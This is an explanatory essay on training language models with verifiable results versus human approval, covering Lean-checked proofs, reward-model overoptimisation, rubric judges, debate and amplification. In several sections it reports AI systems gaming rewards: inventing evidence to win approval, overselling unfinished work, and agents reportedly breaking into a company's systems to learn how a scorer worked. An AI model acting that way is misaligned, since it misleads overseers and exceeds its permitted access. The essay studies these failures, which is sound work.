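The paper also argues that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do for every program. But this limit applies to an algorithm that must handle every possible text. People can still check a particular paper, just as they can often prove that a particular program stops.

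Rewarding a model only for Lean proofs does not directly train it to explain them accurately in words. A developer who wants good explanations needs another signal, which would probably come from human readers.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge instead released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

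The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians also ran several checkers on the code, so the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The Lean statement of the hypothesis could also be faulty, but such an error is unlikely to escape notice. The statement is only a few lines long, and experts can read it and the definitions behind it without reading the proof.

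This result is the closest mathematics has come to a test like a Go match, because people who could not follow the proof could still establish that it succeeded. The proof would have been hard to reward through approval-based training, since no rater could read it.

The announcement doesn't show that Claude's ability came from training on results. Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts, and his expertise played a major part. Lean's check shows that the proof is valid, regardless of how human writing, human approval and checked results were combined in training the model.

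### Looking for a mathematical Move 37

Most experts had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they were wrong about how soon a proof would come. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had not expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. A mathematical Move 37 would instead be a result that experts thought was wrong but a checker confirmed.

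One candidate is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in the 1940s. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and offered a prize for a proof or disproof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, so some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" (Washington Post, 2026), but this was an expert's judgment of the finished argument rather than a check by proof-verification software.

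The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better match. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of n yes-or-no choices meets every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "this or this or this". Trying every set of choices takes 2ⁿ steps, and known methods needed about 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis is that for some fixed number c above 1, every method needs at least about cⁿ steps in the worst case.

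On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that, for every such c, eventually takes fewer than cⁿ steps. Hundreds of research papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the formal version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

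The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic announced a disproof too. It says that among the three researchers organising an independent review, Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated. All three cautioned that their participation did not certify the result.

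If expert raters had scored research plans in advance, most would probably have marked down an attempt to disprove the hypothesis, which could easily have discouraged this discovery. A checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not experts expected the result, and AlphaProof's random choice between proving and disproving would give both sides a chance.

Human judgment is less of a limit once a proof exists, because the proof gives the reasons the theorem is true. An expert who doesn't believe a theorem can go through its proof line by line and change their mind, whereas nobody could tell why Move 37 was good by looking at the board. Human approval is therefore a much better signal for finished proofs than for Go moves, as long as the proofs are short enough to read.

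### What Lean leaves to people

Go's rules supply everything AlphaZero needs for training, while Lean's rules only determine whether a proof is valid, so someone still has to provide the problems. DeepMind generated 80 million from existing human ones, but fewer remained useful for training as AlphaProof mastered them. Variants of a particular problem help AlphaProof solve it, but people chose which problem to target.

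The moves in mathematics are also open-ended. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, while a mathematician can introduce a new definition or even a new field. AlphaProof worked mostly with concepts already in Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues regard building new theories as the main difficulty in going from contests to research. The Riemann proof draws on many existing fields, and mathematicians will need months to find out how many of its ideas are new.

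In one respect, Lean's proof check is a stronger test than a game of Go. A program that has beaten every opponent so far may still lose to the next, as KataGo did to the cyclic attack. A correct proof about all numbers holds for every number anyone tries later, so no opponent can find a hidden weakness in it. However, the program that wrote the proof may still be unable to prove many easy theorems.

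Lean also doesn't show which theorems matter. A program could prove millions of statements about the sums of particular numbers, and Lean would accept them all. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it gave its model and published the results it considered significant. Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open research question. Developers could reward a program for finding lemmas, small theorems that help to prove others, when they shorten later proofs, but the developers would have to decide which later proofs to count.

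People also still have to make sense of the proofs. Impagliazzo told reporters that he would have preferred a human to find the disproof and explain the thinking behind it. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems requires solutions to be correct and pass the automatic checks, but not to be readable.

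## Tasks with no agreed way to win

A proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid, whoever wrote it. For most of the work people give to language models, nobody can write a rule that decides whether a finished attempt succeeded. A program could still check something in each of these tasks:

| Task | What a program could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a long report | Length, and overlap with a summary a person wrote | Whether it kept what the reader needed |
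| Medical advice | Whether it names the right diagnosis, if someone knows it | Whether the patient followed the advice and got better |
| Essay | Spelling, and whether the quotations are real | Whether it is worth reading |
| Week-long software job for an AI agent | Whether the tests pass | Whether people can maintain the code |

People may disagree about what is good. Two editors can read an essay with equal care and rate it differently without either making a mistake, so more careful rating would not settle their disagreement.

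The result may also come late or never. A patient's recovery takes weeks, and most people with minor illnesses recover whatever advice they get. If better advice raised the recovery rate from 90% to 91%, a researcher would need about 27,000 patients, half for each version of the advice, to detect the difference as reliably as in the earlier example of two Go moves. AlphaGo Zero played that many games every 24 minutes or so in its first training run.

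In other tasks a program can check the result, but the check covers only part of what people want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 model that learned to write summaries with high ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary, but the summaries were barely readable.

A week-long agent task can have all of these problems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger, harder tasks. An agent may also be able to reach the scorer itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

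### How far raters agree

When OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, two labellers picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If each labeller independently matches some common opinion with probability q, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% therefore implies a q of about 84%, meaning each labeller differs from the common opinion in roughly one judgment in six.

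Raters can also agree and be wrong. Wen and colleagues asked computer science and engineering students to judge whether programs were correct. Two students' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but a student's verdict correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49. If students were equally accurate and made independent errors, their verdicts would correlate at about 0.24, the square of 0.49. The much higher figure suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes.

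Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions they have no settled view on. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such training labels may reflect how the question was asked instead of what the raters think.

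Honest and consistent raters can still disagree with each other, and RLHF can turn their divided opinion into a nearly uniform style. Suppose 60% of raters prefer formal answers and 40% prefer blunt ones. The reward model then scores formal answers 0.41 points higher. Under the penalty formula given earlier, a model that starts by using each style half the time ends up writing formally 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

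### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, separates crisp tasks, whose results researchers can measure, from fuzzy ones, which take judgment to evaluate. In a post on X, Leike called most alignment research "not very crisp", because evaluating it requires research taste.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help much. The post gives no figures.

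Researchers can sometimes study a fuzzy problem through a crisp one. In one kind of experiment, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger model, on questions whose answers the researchers know but withhold. They measure

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on the right answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong one 75% and the best possible score is 80%, the strong model has recovered 75% of the gap.

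One commenter on the post objected that this number does not measure the hard part of the problem. This is partly fair, because the method works only where someone knows the answers. Another commenter worried that closely related models would share subtle errors of judgment, leaving no independent check on automated research. Leike replied that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time and could correct such errors.

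### Reward models pushed too far

The usual substitute for a win condition is a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score ever higher. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality, or "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

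The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the one in RLHF's penalty. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it runs as follows:

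| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score instead follows d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls.

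Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance. An answer two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in gold. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises. It falls only if something else goes wrong, such as the proxy misjudging answers unlike those it was trained on, which is what worried Karpathy.

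More data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies did little better than chance. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help in these experiments. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The problem remains in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality.

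Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, no training method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, K is the allowed distance from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1% and K is large, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.58σ and 300,000 allow 4.17σ. Ten times as many judgments raise the limit by only 17%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, gains proportional to the square root of ln M fitted the results closely.

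AlphaZero's developers could get more results by running more games, but on tasks with no agreed way to win, each extra comparison takes a person's time and adds less than the one before. The results of both studies are also optimistic about human raters. The experiments define what is good by the judgments of stand-in raters, so they cannot show the effect of mistakes that real raters share.

### Approval without correctness

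Wen and colleagues tested real people. One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. After RLHF, people approved of the models' work more often, but the models' accuracy barely changed:

| | Story questions, reward model built for the task | Story questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
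| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

In one set of results, the judges did worse than random guessing. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests the judges tried.

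The story experiments had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both it and the language model the full story. They also used a newer language model that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as its reward rose.

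They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they do show what can happen when neither the model nor its grader has access to the truth.

The programming result may be sounder, but its reward did not come from human ratings. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which they chose to imitate how people check programs. The reward was therefore closer to a checked result that covers only part of the aim. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows.

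### Written rubrics and model judges

Since 2025 many developers have replaced the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever has one of each: say when to seek urgent care, give the right dose, mention fluids and avoid recommending aspirin. An answer that misses only the dose scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Grading a maths problem with a known answer is the special case where the rubric has one criterion.

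They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
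| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

This approach still depends on human judgment through the reference answers, which let model-written rubrics do as well as human-written ones. People also set the weights, and developers train the judges partly on human preferences.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the scoring both in training and in the study's main comparison, so some of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. The relative gain on multiple-choice science questions with known answers is better evidence, but it was much smaller, at up to 7%.

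*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, supports this suspicion. The researchers trained models on rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions. The researchers measured what share of the criteria that a judge had just started to mark as met were rejected by all three panel members.

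With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. The judges typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim the answer never made, or accepted something merely on the same topic.

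The rubrics themselves had a problem even when the judging was accurate. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

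About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Facts to include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer can mislead or ramble. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy a criterion about safety by adding a stock line telling the reader to see a doctor.

The evidence against the rubrics also comes from models, which may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting. Still, the panel agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as often as experts agree with one another.

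Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric during training, so that a fixed template of phrases no longer pays off reliably.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately adds biases to a judge to study how they lead a model astray, and tests an automatic detector.
- Mahmoud and colleagues let the model see the rubric while answering, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. The two came closer together while the panel's scores were rising and stopped when the scores did, so developers could use this to decide when to stop training.

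Rubrics may be most useful alongside rewards that can be verified. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group got better results by combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones than by using either alone. Other groups used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a game decided by human judgment. Two copies of a model take different sides of a question and make short statements in turn. A person then decides which copy gave the more truthful and useful information. That copy gets +1 and the other −1, so the model can train by self-play.

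Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page contract lets the supplier end it early. One debater says it doesn't, the other quotes clause 41, and the judge only has to read that clause. Similarly, a beginner could learn something about Move 37 by watching two strong players continue from it to the end of the game.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised debate between perfect players, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions than it could with a single adviser. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

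Later studies used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a story and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. In another 2024 study, Google DeepMind researchers found that debate helped when judges lacked information the debaters had, but results were mixed when both had the same information. Much of the measured benefit may therefore come from showing judges the relevant passages.

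A debate can still reward the wrong side. In one case that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the faulty step.

Debate is also vulnerable to the judge's errors. If a false assumption seems obviously true to most people, the honest debater has to overturn it in a few sentences. Debate also suits questions of fact better than questions of taste. Two debaters can point out different things about an essay, but they can't prove that it is worth reading by quoting from it.

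### Amplification

Christiano saw another model for training on human judgment in the training loop of AlphaGo Zero, which he described in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The program's search turns a weak policy into a stronger one, and training then teaches the network to play as the search did. He proposed replacing the search with a person who has help:

1. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current AI assistant.
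2. Developers train the assistant to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
3. The person repeats the process with the improved assistant.

Suppose the first assistant imitates what a person can do in an hour, and each answer in a later round uses ten copies of the previous assistant. An answer then represents 11 hours of human work after one round, 111 after two and 1,111 after three, although nobody has worked on any question for more than an hour. People only have to judge how to split a question and combine the parts, not the whole answer.

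Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea on small algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, using a simple program in place of the person. The assistant learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers to the hard versions. These problems split cleanly into parts, but it is much less clear that an essay or a medical judgment does.

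The comparison between amplification and AlphaGo Zero leaves out the rules and game results that correct AlphaGo Zero's errors. Amplification has no final result to correct its errors, so if people split a question badly or share a false belief, later rounds can build on the mistake.

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) notes that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale, playing strength. An assistant must also want what its users want, and a training loop could make it more capable without preserving that. An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a system built from well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. For example, people who each carry out one step of a calculation may not understand what the whole calculation is for.

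A commenter on Christiano's post thought making the training step safe looked like the hardest part of the plan, because a network trained to copy good answers may behave differently on questions unlike those it trained on. KataGo, which trained in a similar loop, misjudged the rings of stones that it had rarely seen.
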